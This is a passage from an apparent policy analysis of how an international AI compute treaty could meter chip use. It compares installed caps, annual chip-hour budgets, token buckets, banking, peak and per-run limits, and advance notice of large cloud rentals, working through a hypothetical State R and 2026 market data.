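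American companies already hold large stocks of chips that they cannot run. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) relays a Business Insider report on internal Amazon emails. According to the emails, Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's GB300 server racks in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion worth in each month after that. Some of its data centres lacked the power to switch the racks on, so the company stored them in warehouses. A spokesperson called storing them "best business practice". If a rack of 72 chips costs $4–5 million, a $3 billion monthly delivery contains 43,000 to 54,000 chips, more than twice State R's whole cap. The emails do not show how many racks were in storage at any one time.

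Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, argues that most of the industry's AI chips are uninstalled. Zitron cites a source who put Microsoft's stock at about 2.2 million chips, and a Bloomberg report that only about two of the company's 12 gigawatts of capacity centre on AI chips. These figures don't support the claim, because the two gigawatts out of 12 show how capacity is split between AI chips and ordinary servers, not how many chips are in storage.

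Growth rates allow a rough estimate of the share of chips too new to be running. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that worldwide AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes a lag of several months between the sale of a chip and its deployment. If the lag is three months, the chips now running are those sold up to three months ago, when the total was about 26% smaller, so roughly a quarter of all the computing power sold so far would not yet be in service. With growth of 2.5-fold a year, the share would be about a fifth. The estimate ignores retired chips, but it suggests that a cap based on sales and one based on running chips would differ substantially even if nobody hoarded chips.

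In China, the main problem has been a lack of suitable customers. During the early 2020s, companies built many data centres in the west, where electricity is cheap. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chipmaker warns that rushed AI data center capacity could remain idle* reports that many of them stood idle or ran at 20% to 30% utilisation, partly because the distance to customers in the east slowed responses. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* also attributes the low use to competition between governments and speculative building. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* cites an MIT Technology Review report that up to 80% of the newly built capacity was unused.

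Official utilisation figures are much higher. China's industry ministry put the utilisation of computing facilities nationwide at 71.4% in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). The AI capacity in the title is 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second, or about 2.2 million H100s if it is a 16-bit peak rate. If the ministry's percentage applied to those chips, about 630,000 H100-equivalents would be idle on average. But the percentage covers all computing facilities, not only AI chips, and the announcement does not define utilisation.

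Part of the disagreement may come from people counting different things as use. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, said in November 2026 that surplus and shortage coexisted. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), Zheng says capacity is tight at peak hours and idle at other times, and proposes separately measuring how many chips are in racks, how many the operator has allocated to customers and how many are doing useful work. A treaty needs the same separation because a single national percentage could count a chip that a customer has booked but not used as either in use or idle. Such a chip is allocated in Zheng's terms but idle in the site balance.

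### When to verify a shutdown

Inspectors need to prove that an idle chip is off only if an unmetered claim of idleness would reduce the amount charged to someone's budget, or if a state wants to keep more chips than its old cap allowed by promising to leave the surplus off. If State R's budget is charged for the chips it reserves, whether or not it uses them, it gains nothing by claiming that they did no work. Where a site has reliable meters, they can show whether a powered chip was in use.

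For a long shutdown, inspectors could record the chips' serial numbers, disconnect the power and network cables, seal the racks, and return without warning to check the seals. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would make this easier because it would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. It would also require monitoring of a warehouse full of racks, which would far exceed the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

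Seals cannot prevent a restart, but they make it visible and slow it down. The delay depends on the site. An owner could reconnect sealed racks in a finished data centre within days, while restarting racks stored because their site has no electricity might take months. The parties could reasonably ask for more frequent visits to the finished data centre.

Short breakdowns are harder to verify, since inspectors cannot visit each time a chip fails for an hour. The parties could let each site exclude a fixed share of its hours without proof, but even a small share could be enough for a large run. At the 50,000-chip data centre, 5% of 1,000 hours is 2.5 million chip-hours, and a run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 700,000, or 1.4% of the site's total. Hours scattered over thousands of chips would be of little use for such a run, so inspectors should focus on long outages that affect whole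 racks at once. They could count any out-of-service hours the host cannot document as used. If the host proves two million of its three million out-of-service hours, for example, the other million would count against its budget.

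## Choosing the accounting period

A budget of 175.2 million chip-hours is incomplete until the parties choose the period it covers. An installed cap needs no such period, because 20,000 chips can never supply more than 20,000 chip-hours in an hour. Under a budget, State R can use the same 876,000 chip-hours by running 100 chips for a year or 36,500 chips for a day. The length of the accounting period determines how far State R can concentrate its use in this way, and it affects how soon the other parties can tell that State R has exceeded the budget.

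### The boundary problem

Suppose the budget follows the calendar year. State R uses no AI chips until the middle of December, then rents 500,000 and uses up all of the year's budget by New Year's Eve. On 1 January it receives a new budget, keeps the chips and uses that up too. Between 17 December and 15 January it uses 350.4 million chip-hours and performs 5.0 × 10²⁶ operations. Its own 20,000 chips would take two years to do the same, yet State R stays within its budget in both years.

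To do this, State R would have to go without computing for eleven months on either side, which few governments would accept. A milder version is more plausible. If State R spends half of each year's budget running 10,000 chips throughout both years and saves the rest, it can still add 250,000 chips for the same month and perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations on them.

A quota that restarts on a fixed date lets a buyer use two periods' allowances in quick succession. The AI Diffusion Rule's limit on licence-free shipments restarted each calendar year, and Mince (2025) notes in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* that it did not restrict the number of shipments. A buyer could have taken a full year's amount, about 1,700 H100s, on 31 December and the same again the next day.

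A rolling window would remove the doubling by limiting State R to 175.2 million chip-hours in any 365 consecutive days, so late December and early January would share one budget. Each hour of use would count for a year and then drop out of the total. State R could still use a year's budget in 15 days, and do so again on the same dates the next year.

Shorter periods reduce the burst further. The table gives the most computing State R could do in one uninterrupted burst on 500,000 chips if its average allowance stayed at 20,000 chips.

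| Period | Allowance (chip-hours) | Calendar period | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 175.2 million | 5.0 × 10²⁶ operations in 29 days | 2.5 × 10²⁶ in 15 days |
| Quarter | 43.8 million | 1.2 × 10²⁶ in 7 days | 6.2 × 10²⁵ in 4 days |
| Fortnight | 6.7 million | 1.9 × 10²⁵ in 27 hours | 9.6 × 10²⁴ in 13 hours |

None of these periods limits the size of a training run, because developers can save a partly trained model and resume when the next allowance arrives. A short period only makes the run take longer. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes six days on 500,000 chips, which an annual budget permits. Under a rolling fortnightly budget, the same run takes about 20 weeks, nearly as long as it would on State R's own 20,000 chips.

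### What short periods cost

Baker (2019), in *And now for something completely different*, recounts that IBM at first charged customers for mainframe software according to the installed capacity of their machine. From 2002 they could pay according to their peak rolling four-hour average of use, and in May 2019 IBM announced a price based on the year's total use.

For the rolling average, IBM averages use over four hours, recalculates the figure every hour, and bases the month's bill on the highest value. According to IBM's planning guide (2023), short spikes average out, while longer ones raise the figure in proportion to their length and size. If a machine has several partitions, IBM adds their use hour by hour before finding the peak. In the guide's example, two partitions peak at 60 and 80 units at different times, so the customer pays for a combined peak of 135, not 140. A treaty should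 add the use of a state's domestic and rented chips in the same way, or it would count a job twice when State R moves it from one to the other.

A four-hour accounting period is so short that the limit is almost a cap on installed chips. If State R could average no more than 20,000 chips over any four hours, it could run 500,000 chips for less than ten minutes in that time.

IBM's *Understanding the MSU Consumption metric in an Enterprise Consumption Solution* (2019) illustrates the later change with three patterns of use. Each totals 1,200 units over 24 intervals, an average of 50, but one has a spike of about 140. Under the rolling average, the spike determines the bill, whereas under the new method all three count the same. IBM presented this as a relief to customers, who no longer had to watch whether a job would create an expensive peak. According to the 2023 guide, the new method also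 suits seasonal businesses and removes the need to limit machines artificially.

IBM could ignore peaks because it wanted payment for use, however the use was spread, whereas the parties to a treaty would worry most about the pattern with the spike. But the complaint about short periods also applies to a treaty, because AI services have busy seasons. Suppose State R's firms run 25,000 chips in one quarter and about 18,300 in each of the other three. Their yearly total is 175.2 million chip-hours, which exactly meets the annual budget, but under a quarterly budget State R is 11 million over in the busy quarter. Its firms would have to turn customers away or State R would break the treaty, even though nothing about its computing is alarming.

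### The token bucket

Network engineers have a rule that tolerates a busy season but not a huge burst. An internet provider may sell a customer a steady rate of data, but data comes in bursts, so the provider has to decide how large a burst to accept. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes the usual method. Tokens are added to an imaginary bucket at a steady rate, and the customer needs one for each packet of data. A customer who sends little saves up tokens, until the bucket is full and further tokens are lost, and can later use them all at once. When the bucket is empty, the customer can send only as fast as new tokens arrive.

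For State R, each token would be one chip-hour. Two numbers describe the rule: r, the rate at which the bucket fills, and b, the amount it holds. In any window of length t,

consumption ≤ b + r·t

This bound holds because the bucket contains at most b when the window opens, gains r·t while it is open, and can never go below zero. The window can start at any moment, so there is no boundary to exploit. The internet standard *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997) applies the same bound to data "over all time periods" and adds a maximum sending rate, which would correspond to a peak limit on chips.

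Let r be 20,000 chips, as in the old cap, and let b be 30 days' allowance, or 14.4 million chip-hours. If State R starts with a full bucket and runs 500,000 chips, it uses 500,000 chip-hours every hour and gains 20,000, a net loss of 480,000. The bucket is empty after 30 hours, when State R has used 15 million chip-hours and performed about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, 4% of what the calendar-year budget allowed it around New Year. After that, it can keep 20,000 chips running, or stop all its chips and wait 30 days for the bucket to refill.

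The depth of the bucket determines how large a burst can be. With these figures, each day's allowance in the bucket is enough to run 500,000 chips for one hour.

| Bucket holds | Time on 500,000 chips | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | – |
| 1 day's allowance | 1 hour | 7.1 × 10²³ |
| 7 days' | 7 hours | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 days' | 30 hours | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 91 days' | 3.8 days | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
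| 365 days' | 15 days | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 730 days' | 30 days | 5.2 × 10²⁶ |

The installed cap and the annual budget are the two ends of this table. If the bucket holds nothing, State R can never use more than 20,000 chips at once, wherever the chips are. This matches the old cap, except that State R may own surplus chips as long as they don't count as consumption. If the bucket holds a year's allowance, the largest burst is about the same as under a rolling annual budget. A calendar-year budget corresponds to a bucket that holds two years' allowance, because State R can spend two budgets back to back. The parties can also choose a bucket depth between the cap and the budget.

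A 30-day bucket easily covers State R's busy season. Running 25,000 chips drains it by only 5,000 chip-hours an hour, so a full bucket lasts 120 days, and the three quieter quarters refill it. The best argument for the bucket over any calendar period is that it permits this pattern, which a quarterly budget forbids, while allowing a much smaller burst than the quarterly budget does.

The same depth has a modest effect on very large training runs. Dividing b by r gives the "burst time" (Wroclawski, 1997), the time it takes to send the largest burst at the normal rate. For State R this is 30 days, which is also the most time the bucket can save on any run. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 146 days on 20,000 chips. With a full bucket and enough rented chips, State R could finish it in 116 days.

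One weakness of the bucket that the parties would need to deal with is that a state that begins with a full bucket can use 189.6 million chip-hours in the next 365 days, 8% more than its annual budget. If the parties want a strict annual total, they can apply the annual budget alongside the bucket, as network operators often combine a small bucket for peaks with a larger one for the average.

The other weakness is that states could pool their reserves. The textbook chapter shows that when several senders, each with its own bucket, all send at once, their traffic can burst as if from one bucket of the combined size. In a network this happens mostly by chance, but allied states could arrange it. Ten states, each with State R's allowance, could put their full buckets into one project, run 500,000 chips for 20 days and perform 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Either a per-run limit or a rule that a joint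 project may draw on only one state's reserve would prevent this.

### Enforcing the limit in advance

A network can delay a packet that exceeds the limit, drop it, or mark it and let it through. A host state could likewise hold a job until State R's bucket has refilled, refuse it, or run it and report the excess. Reporting alone is risky if the job is a training run, since State R keeps the finished model whatever penalty follows.

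Chips could also enforce the limit themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes cryptographic keys that each license a chip to perform a set number of operations. The chip then shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new key. A licensing body could issue keys to State R at the refill rate, but State R could hoard them for years because they expire only when the operations are used up. If unused keys also lapsed after 30 days, State R's stock could never exceed 30 days' allowance, and its consumption would stay within the bucket's limit.

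### Saving, borrowing and losing allowances

Emissions trading systems have the longest record of letting companies shift allowances between periods. In these systems, a government issues permits, each for one tonne of greenhouse gas, and companies must hold enough to cover their emissions in each compliance period. Banking means saving unused permits for a later period, and borrowing means using permits that the company expects to receive later. According to the OECD's *Emissions trading systems* (2025), most systems allow banking, with limits on time and quantity, but few allow borrowing.

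In emissions trading systems, banking allowances rewards companies for cutting emissions early, but it can also carry a surplus from a bad year far into the future. Borrowing allowances postpones the cuts, appeals most to the companies least able to repay, and gives every borrower a reason to lobby for weaker targets or for the end of the system. These points come from *Banking and Borrowing* (2023), a short guide by the International Carbon Action Partnership, a forum of governments that run such systems.

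Unlimited banking would be worse for computing than for emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage in whichever month a factory emits it, so a climate regulator can be less strict about timing. Saved chip-hours, however, become more useful when a state uses them together. If State R used half its budget for three years and banked the rest, it would have 438 million chip-hours in the fourth year, enough to run 500,000 chips for 37 days and perform 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

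*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) nevertheless proposes banking without a stated limit. AI companies would receive annual allowances for running models, which they could sell or save. The proposal aims to save energy and help small companies compete, and it does not cover training. In the paper's model, the price of an allowance adds to the cost of every operation, so a company always performs fewer operations than it would without the system. But the model covers a single year and omits banking, so this result does not apply to a company that saves allowances for several years and then uses them at once.

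Borrowing is riskier in a treaty because a state can withdraw. State R could borrow next year's budget, train a model with it and leave before the debt falls due. Borrowing also adds to a burst exactly as banking does. If the parties let State R's balance fall ten days' allowance below zero, a 30-day bucket allows the same burst as a 40-day one. They would do better to make the bucket deeper and forbid debt, since a state that leaves would then owe nothing.

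A longer accounting period has the same effect as allowing both banking and borrowing. Compliance periods in emissions trading typically last one to three years, and ICAP compares the freedom within a period to unlimited use of both. With a three-year calendar budget, State R could perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations around the boundary between two periods, more than Aguirre's proposed cap on the total computation used for a single model.

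A budget that expires at the end of the calendar year encourages pointless jobs in December, much as the supercomputing centres' cut-off dates would. A bucket spreads the losses out, because once it is full, State R loses 20,000 chip-hours of allowance for every hour its chips stand idle. State R still gains nothing by leaving chips idle at that point, but it never has a large balance about to expire. A deeper bucket wastes less allowance but permits a bigger burst of use. The seasonal pattern described above needs a reserve of about 23 days' allowance, so a 30-day bucket leaves some room for a bad forecast without encouraging much abuse.

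### How soon a breach shows

The European Union's emissions trading system is a poor model for detecting breaches quickly. Companies account for their emissions by calendar year. According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, a company must submit a verified report by 31 March of the following year and hand over its permits by 30 September. The German authority, DEHSt, checks compliance on 1 October, according to its *Surrendering of allowances*. If State R were on this timetable and exceeded its budget in January 2027, the others would see the report by the end of March 2028 and establish a breach six months later.

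The slow pace of the EU's carbon market probably helps companies that are merely disorganised. *EU ETS non-compliance rate dips following surrender deadline extension* (Szabo, 2024) reports that the share of installations and aircraft operators in breach fell below 3% in 2024, for the first time in four years, after the EU moved the deadline back by five months. Some companies still leave the job until late, and in September 2026 a trader expected smaller ones to buy permits close to the deadline, according to S&P Global's *EU allowances to remain well supported in Q4* (2026). Companies that miss the deadline pay €100 per tonne, adjusted for inflation, and the authorities publish their names. A fine works tolerably well for a company that is short of permits, but it would hardly matter to a government that had already trained the model it wanted.

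The parties can get reports sooner without shortening the accounting period. IBM calculates its rolling average every hour but collects reports monthly, and customers must send them by the ninth of the following month. IBM therefore learns of any peak within six weeks. A customer who sends no report pays for that month as if the machine had run at full capacity. The same assumption would be a good default for a state that fails to report.

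More frequent reports reveal a breach sooner, but they don't change what counts as a breach. Under an annual budget, State R may use 500,000 chips for six days to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, and even hourly reports would show only that it had used 40% of its allowance. Under the 30-day bucket, the same run would exceed the limit after 30 hours, with 110 hours left. The other parties could then protest, or ask the host to switch the chips off, before State R has a finished model.

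To decide how quickly they need to know, the parties could borrow from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) starts from the time that a state would need to turn a given material into metal parts for a bomb. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, it estimates 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months if the material is in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary set the matching goals for detection:

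- one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside irradiated fuel, including plutonium already separated from it
- three months for such material in irradiated fuel
- one year for low-enriched uranium and other material that needs further processing

The agency could relax these goals for states where it had found no sign of undeclared activity. The goals are still compromises, because a month is longer than the estimated time for material that is already metal.

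Besides these goals for sudden diversion, the IAEA has a test for slow diversion, in which a state removes small amounts that add up to enough for a bomb over an accounting period. A computing treaty needs both kinds of check. Frequent reports would reveal a sudden burst of use, and a yearly reconciliation of the accounts could expose hidden use too small to show up in any single report.

The computing equivalent of conversion time is the time a state needs to finish a dangerous training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 146 days on State R's own chips, but six days on 500,000 chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, design their verification methods for uses that occupy thousands of chips for several months. Monthly reports would be frequent enough for those uses, but even fortnightly reports, like the company disclosures that Dean and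 Larsen propose, could arrive after a six-day run had ended. The reporting interval therefore has to depend on the largest cluster State R could obtain, including rented chips, rather than on the size of its budget.

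## Short rentals of very large clusters

A burst rental is a very large cluster rented for days or weeks, typically for one training run. Suppose State R switches off its own chips for the year and spends its whole annual budget of 175.2 million chip-hours on 500,000 rented H100s. The budget lasts 350 hours, or 14.6 days. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, all for one model.

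Whether State R has broken the treaty depends on which limit it signed:

| Limit | What inspectors record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Installed cap, by location | No additional chips in State R | Compliance |
| Annual budget | An average of 20,000 chips over the year | Compliance, with nothing left over |
| 30-day bucket | An empty bucket after 30 hours | Breach for the remaining 320 hours |
| Peak limit of 20,000 chips | 500,000 chips at once | 25 times the limit |

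The case is extreme because State R's firms have no computing for the other 50 weeks. A government could more easily run 10,000 chips at home all year and use the other half of the budget abroad. That half would cover 500,000 chips for 7.3 days, enough to train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

### What the burst gains

State R's own 20,000 chips would take until the end of the year to perform the same 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the burst starts on 1 January, the model is ready in mid-January, 50 weeks sooner. State R could instead start the burst in mid-December and finish on the same day as the slow run, using training methods that are 50 weeks newer.

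*The longest training run*, a 2022 analysis for Epoch AI, explains why the newer methods matter. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer with a fixed sum of money who wants the best model by a deadline T. If the developer buys chips and starts at time S, the computing done by the deadline is

H(S) × (T − S)

where H(S) is the computing per year that the money buys at time S. H grows at a rate g, so a short delay raises the first factor and shortens the second. The two effects balance when T − S = 1/g. A longer run loses to one that starts later on better hardware. With hardware improving at about 28% a year, the best length is 3.6 years. Better training methods have the same effect as better hardware, and including them shortens it to 1.2 years.

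Epoch AI has since updated its estimates to a threefold improvement in methods and a 1.35-fold increase in computing per dollar each year. At those rates, the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. State R's cap is in H100-equivalents, so better hardware would make its chips cheaper without allowing it any more computing. If only better methods count, the best length is about 11 months. State R could start its slow run five weeks late, but this would improve the result by less than 1%.

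The burst avoids the trade-off almost entirely. If methods improve threefold a year, using methods that are 50 weeks newer makes each operation about 2.9 times as effective. State R's December burst would therefore equal a run of about 7 × 10²⁶ operations with January's methods. Epoch AI's range of two- to sixfold a year gives a gain of 1.9 to 5.6 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a survey from February 2026, compares three estimates in which the computing needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, which is close to Epoch AI's central figure. State R would get the full gain only if its developers knew the new methods, and companies keep many of theirs secret.

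Sevilla and colleagues noticed that a developer who rents chips, and needs only a small fraction of those available, has a strong incentive to wait as long as possible and then train very briefly on many more of them. They did not study this case in depth because the companies that trained the largest models mostly owned their hardware. It is doubtful that State R would need only a small fraction of the available chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which 500,000 would be 2.5%, but most of those chips already have users.

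### What the market offers in 2026

Cloud providers rent clusters by the day, but the standard offers are small. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells short reservations called Capacity Blocks. According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, a customer can book up to eight weeks ahead, for between one and 182 days, and can hold up to 64 machines per block and 256 in total, or 2,048 chips at eight per machine. In 2024, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML expands to P4d instances* gave the same limit per block but a maximum term of 14 days.

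Google accepts requests for up to 80 GPU machines at a time, for one to 90 days. It requires 87 hours' notice for these machines and six hours' for its own AI chips, and promises a decision within a minute, according to Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*. SF Compute, an exchange where customers can also resell time they don't need, advertises contracts ranging from one machine for one hour to thousands of machines for several years.

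State R would need 245 separate AWS customers, each reserving the maximum, to assemble 500,000 chips this way. In spring 2026, it would have struggled to rent even a few dozen chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that providers had sold out of chips for immediate rental, and that half of the providers SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none. Most rentals run for at least six months. Clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts, which hold about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, are usually rented to AI companies for four or five years.

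A few companies have nevertheless rented hundreds of thousands of chips on much shorter commitments. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rented the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Anthropic expected access to the site's more than 220,000 chips within the month, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. By June the deal covered about 325,000 chips at two sites for $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a comparison of the two companies' filings by Cape Fear Advisors (2026). After three months, either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Musk called it a 180-day lease.

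The terms have since become longer. According to Anthropic's October filing, the price is about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, and neither side can give notice until the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Google has a similar contract with SpaceX at $920 million a month, which it can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

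This flexibility is expensive. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its $567 million operating loss mainly on short-term computing, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. Anthropic took delivery of $5.0 billion worth of short-term computing in three months (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). SpaceX's June price works out at about $5.27 per chip-hour. If Anthropic paid that price for all of its short-term computing, it bought about 950 million chip-hours in the quarter, more than five times State R's annual budget.

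Sites large enough for the burst are also appearing. Musk planned to have more than a million chips running at Colossus 2 by the end of 2026, according to *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除*, a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Most are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is faster than the H100. State R would need only 200,000 chips for the same burst if each were two and a half times as fast as an H100.

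The minimum term is therefore a bigger obstacle for State R than the cluster's size. If State R took over the June contract and all 325,000 chips were H100s, it would use up its annual budget in about 22 days but have to keep paying for another five months. If the treaty counts reserved chips, the 180-day lease uses 1.4 billion chip-hours, eight times State R's annual budget. State R can stay within the budget by leaving the chips idle after the 22 days if the treaty counts only occupied time.

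Subletting weakens the stricter rule. State R could sublet the chips after 22 days, and the remaining hours would then count against the new customers' states. It would probably find takers quickly in a market like that of 2026, since SemiAnalysis knew of customers who were already dividing up and subletting their clusters.

### Practical obstacles

A burst needs chips that can work together. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. If a company has this trouble with its own sites, State R could hardly combine hundreds of small reservations from rival providers into one cluster. It would need a single very large site, or several that their owner had built to work as one. Few such sites exist, so inspectors would know which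 ones to check.

Hardware failures also become more frequent as the cluster grows. SF Compute warns customers that failures are guaranteed at certain scales. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook of OPT, a language model that Meta released in 2022. OPT's developers could not keep 128 machines training for more than one or two days without a failure that needed a manual fix. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 500,000 would have one every three to six minutes. Spare chips and automatic restarts have made failures less disruptive since then, but State R would have to get both working on a cluster its engineers had never used.

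Start-up problems take up a larger share of a short run. If the engineers need three days to get all 500,000 chips working together, they lose a fifth of the 14.6 days, or 36 million chip-hours. The same delay on State R's own chips would take up less than 1% of the year. Utilisation would probably also be lower, because more chips have to exchange results before each adjustment of the weights. At 25% utilisation instead of 40%, the same rental would yield 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

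The training data has to be ready on the first day. A model with one trillion parameters would need about 42 trillion tokens to use up 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, at six operations per parameter per token. The cluster would process 33 million tokens a second for two weeks. State R could collect and filter the text beforehand and test its code on a small cluster, but it would have little time to correct a mistake that appeared only at full size. If the engineers had to discard the first five days of training, they would lose a third of the year's budget.

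Price alone would not deter a government. In October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The burst would cost $480–620 million at those rates and about $920 million at SpaceX's June rate. A single order for 500,000 chips would push the price up, but a state that considers the model important enough could afford even the six-month lease, at about $7.5 billion.

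### Peak limits and per-run limits

A peak limit restricts how many chips a state uses at once, counting owned and rented chips together. A limit of 20,000 rules out the burst. It also rules out State R's busy season of 25,000 chips, so the parties would lose most of the flexibility that led them to choose a budget. With a higher limit, such as 60,000, State R could still use its whole annual budget on one model, but the run would take 122 days instead of 14.6.

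Inspectors can check a peak limit without knowing what the chips are computing, but they need to add up figures from every host for each hour. Otherwise State R could rent 50,000 chips in each of ten countries and appear compliant in all of them, although the distance between the sites would make the chips much less useful for a single run.

A per-run limit restricts the operations that go into one model, however many chips perform them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) mentions a threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster and an initial ceiling of 10²⁵ operations for a training run. The burst runs at about five times the cluster threshold and uses 25 times the training-run ceiling. State R's own chips would stay well below the cluster threshold but reach the training-run ceiling in 14.6 days, so a per-run limit also stops the slow run, which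 a peak limit allows.

A per-run limit alone would let State R rent 500,000 chips and train 25 models of 10²⁵ operations each. State R could also divide one long run into 25 parts, each starting from the weights produced by the previous part. The limit therefore has to cover all the computing that went into a model, as Aguirre's proposed cap does. Inspectors would have to establish which jobs contributed to each model, and they cannot do that by counting chips.

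Better training methods also weaken a fixed per-run limit. If they improve threefold a year, a run of 10²⁵ operations next year will achieve what takes 3 × 10²⁵ today. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly revise the threshold, lowering it when a model matches an earlier one's test results with less computing. A peak limit needs the same revision, since a given number of chips can train a better model each year.

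### Advance notice

The parties could require the host to give advance notice of every large reservation, say 30 days for more than 10,000 chips, stating the customer, the number of chips and the dates. Unlike a report on past use, this would give the other parties time to ask questions or object. Notice alone would not block a rental, so those parties would also need the right to stop or postpone one that would break one of the other limits.

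State R's firms could evade the threshold by splitting a large rental into 60 reservations of about 8,300 chips each, made through different subsidiaries and providers. To prevent this, the threshold would have to apply to the total for each customer and its parent company, and providers would have to check who their customers are. Only two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such checks. Four require approval before a training run, but the comparison has no category for notice of large rentals.

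Resale is another gap. A trading company could hold 500,000 chips for years, report them properly, and then resell them to State R overnight. The duty to give notice should apply to transfers as well as new reservations.

A 30-day notice period would be much longer than the market's own notice periods, and it would delay companies whose demand grew unexpectedly. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), which means it roughly tripled in three months. It announced the Colossus 1 rental on 6 May and expected the chips within the month. Under a 30-day rule, its customers might have waited twice as long.

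### A higher charge for high concurrency

The parties could make large clusters use up the budget faster instead of forbidding them, but a mild penalty would do little. If every chip above the 60,000th counted double, running 500,000 chips would use up 940,000 chip-hours of the budget every hour. The budget would then last 7.8 days, long enough for 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is more than half of what State R wanted.

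A charge that rises with the size of the cluster works better. If State R runs n chips and n is above 20,000, the parties could multiply the charge by n/20,000. Each hour on 500,000 chips would then be charged at 25 times the normal rate, and the budget would run out after 14 hours and 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. State R could train a small model quickly or a large one slowly. To complete a run of 10²⁶ operations within its annual budget, it could use at most 50,000 chips and would need 59 days.

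That is still only half the 116 days the same run takes with a 30-day bucket. The charge also applies to harmless use. In State R's busy season, its 25,000 chips would count as 31,250, which would bring its yearly total to 189 million chip-hours, 8% over the budget, even though the chips ran no more hours than before.

Companies would probably respond to a concurrency charge by moving work to quieter times. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic already schedules its training around customers' busiest hours to reduce costs. The charge would reward State R's firms for doing the same, because keeping total use steady would cost less than letting it vary. NERSC's discount for large jobs has the opposite effect.

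### A peak limit with a 30-day bucket

The bucket and the peak limit work well together. If p is the peak limit, State R's consumption in any window of length t has to satisfy both limits:

consumption ≤ p·t and consumption ≤ b + r·t

The first limit is stricter in short windows and the second in long ones. The two are equal at t = b/(p − r), which is how long State R can stay at the peak if it starts with a full bucket. With a refill rate r of 20,000 chips, a bucket b of 14.4 million chip-hours and a peak p of 60,000 chips, that is 360 hours, or 15 days. In that time State R uses 21.6 million chip-hours and performs about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, one-eighth of the original burst. It must then return to 20,000 chips.

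| Peak limit | Time at the peak | Operations in that time | Operations on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 chips | 30 days | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 60,000 chips | 15 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 100,000 chips | 7.5 days | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| None, with 500,000 chips rented | 30 hours | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

A lower peak limit allows more operations before the bucket is empty, because the burst lasts longer and the bucket keeps refilling during it. This does not increase the total allowance, because without a peak limit State R could perform the same 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 15 days by emptying the bucket in 30 hours and then running 20,000 chips for the rest of that time.

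The peak limit gives more time to react. With the bucket alone, State R can rent 500,000 chips and break no rule for the first 30 hours, by which time it has performed two-thirds of those operations. With the peak limit, it is in breach as soon as it uses more than 60,000 chips. A government willing to break one limit may break both, but the host would know from the size of the order that it was about to help break the treaty. If large reservations also require notice, the other parties would know before training began.

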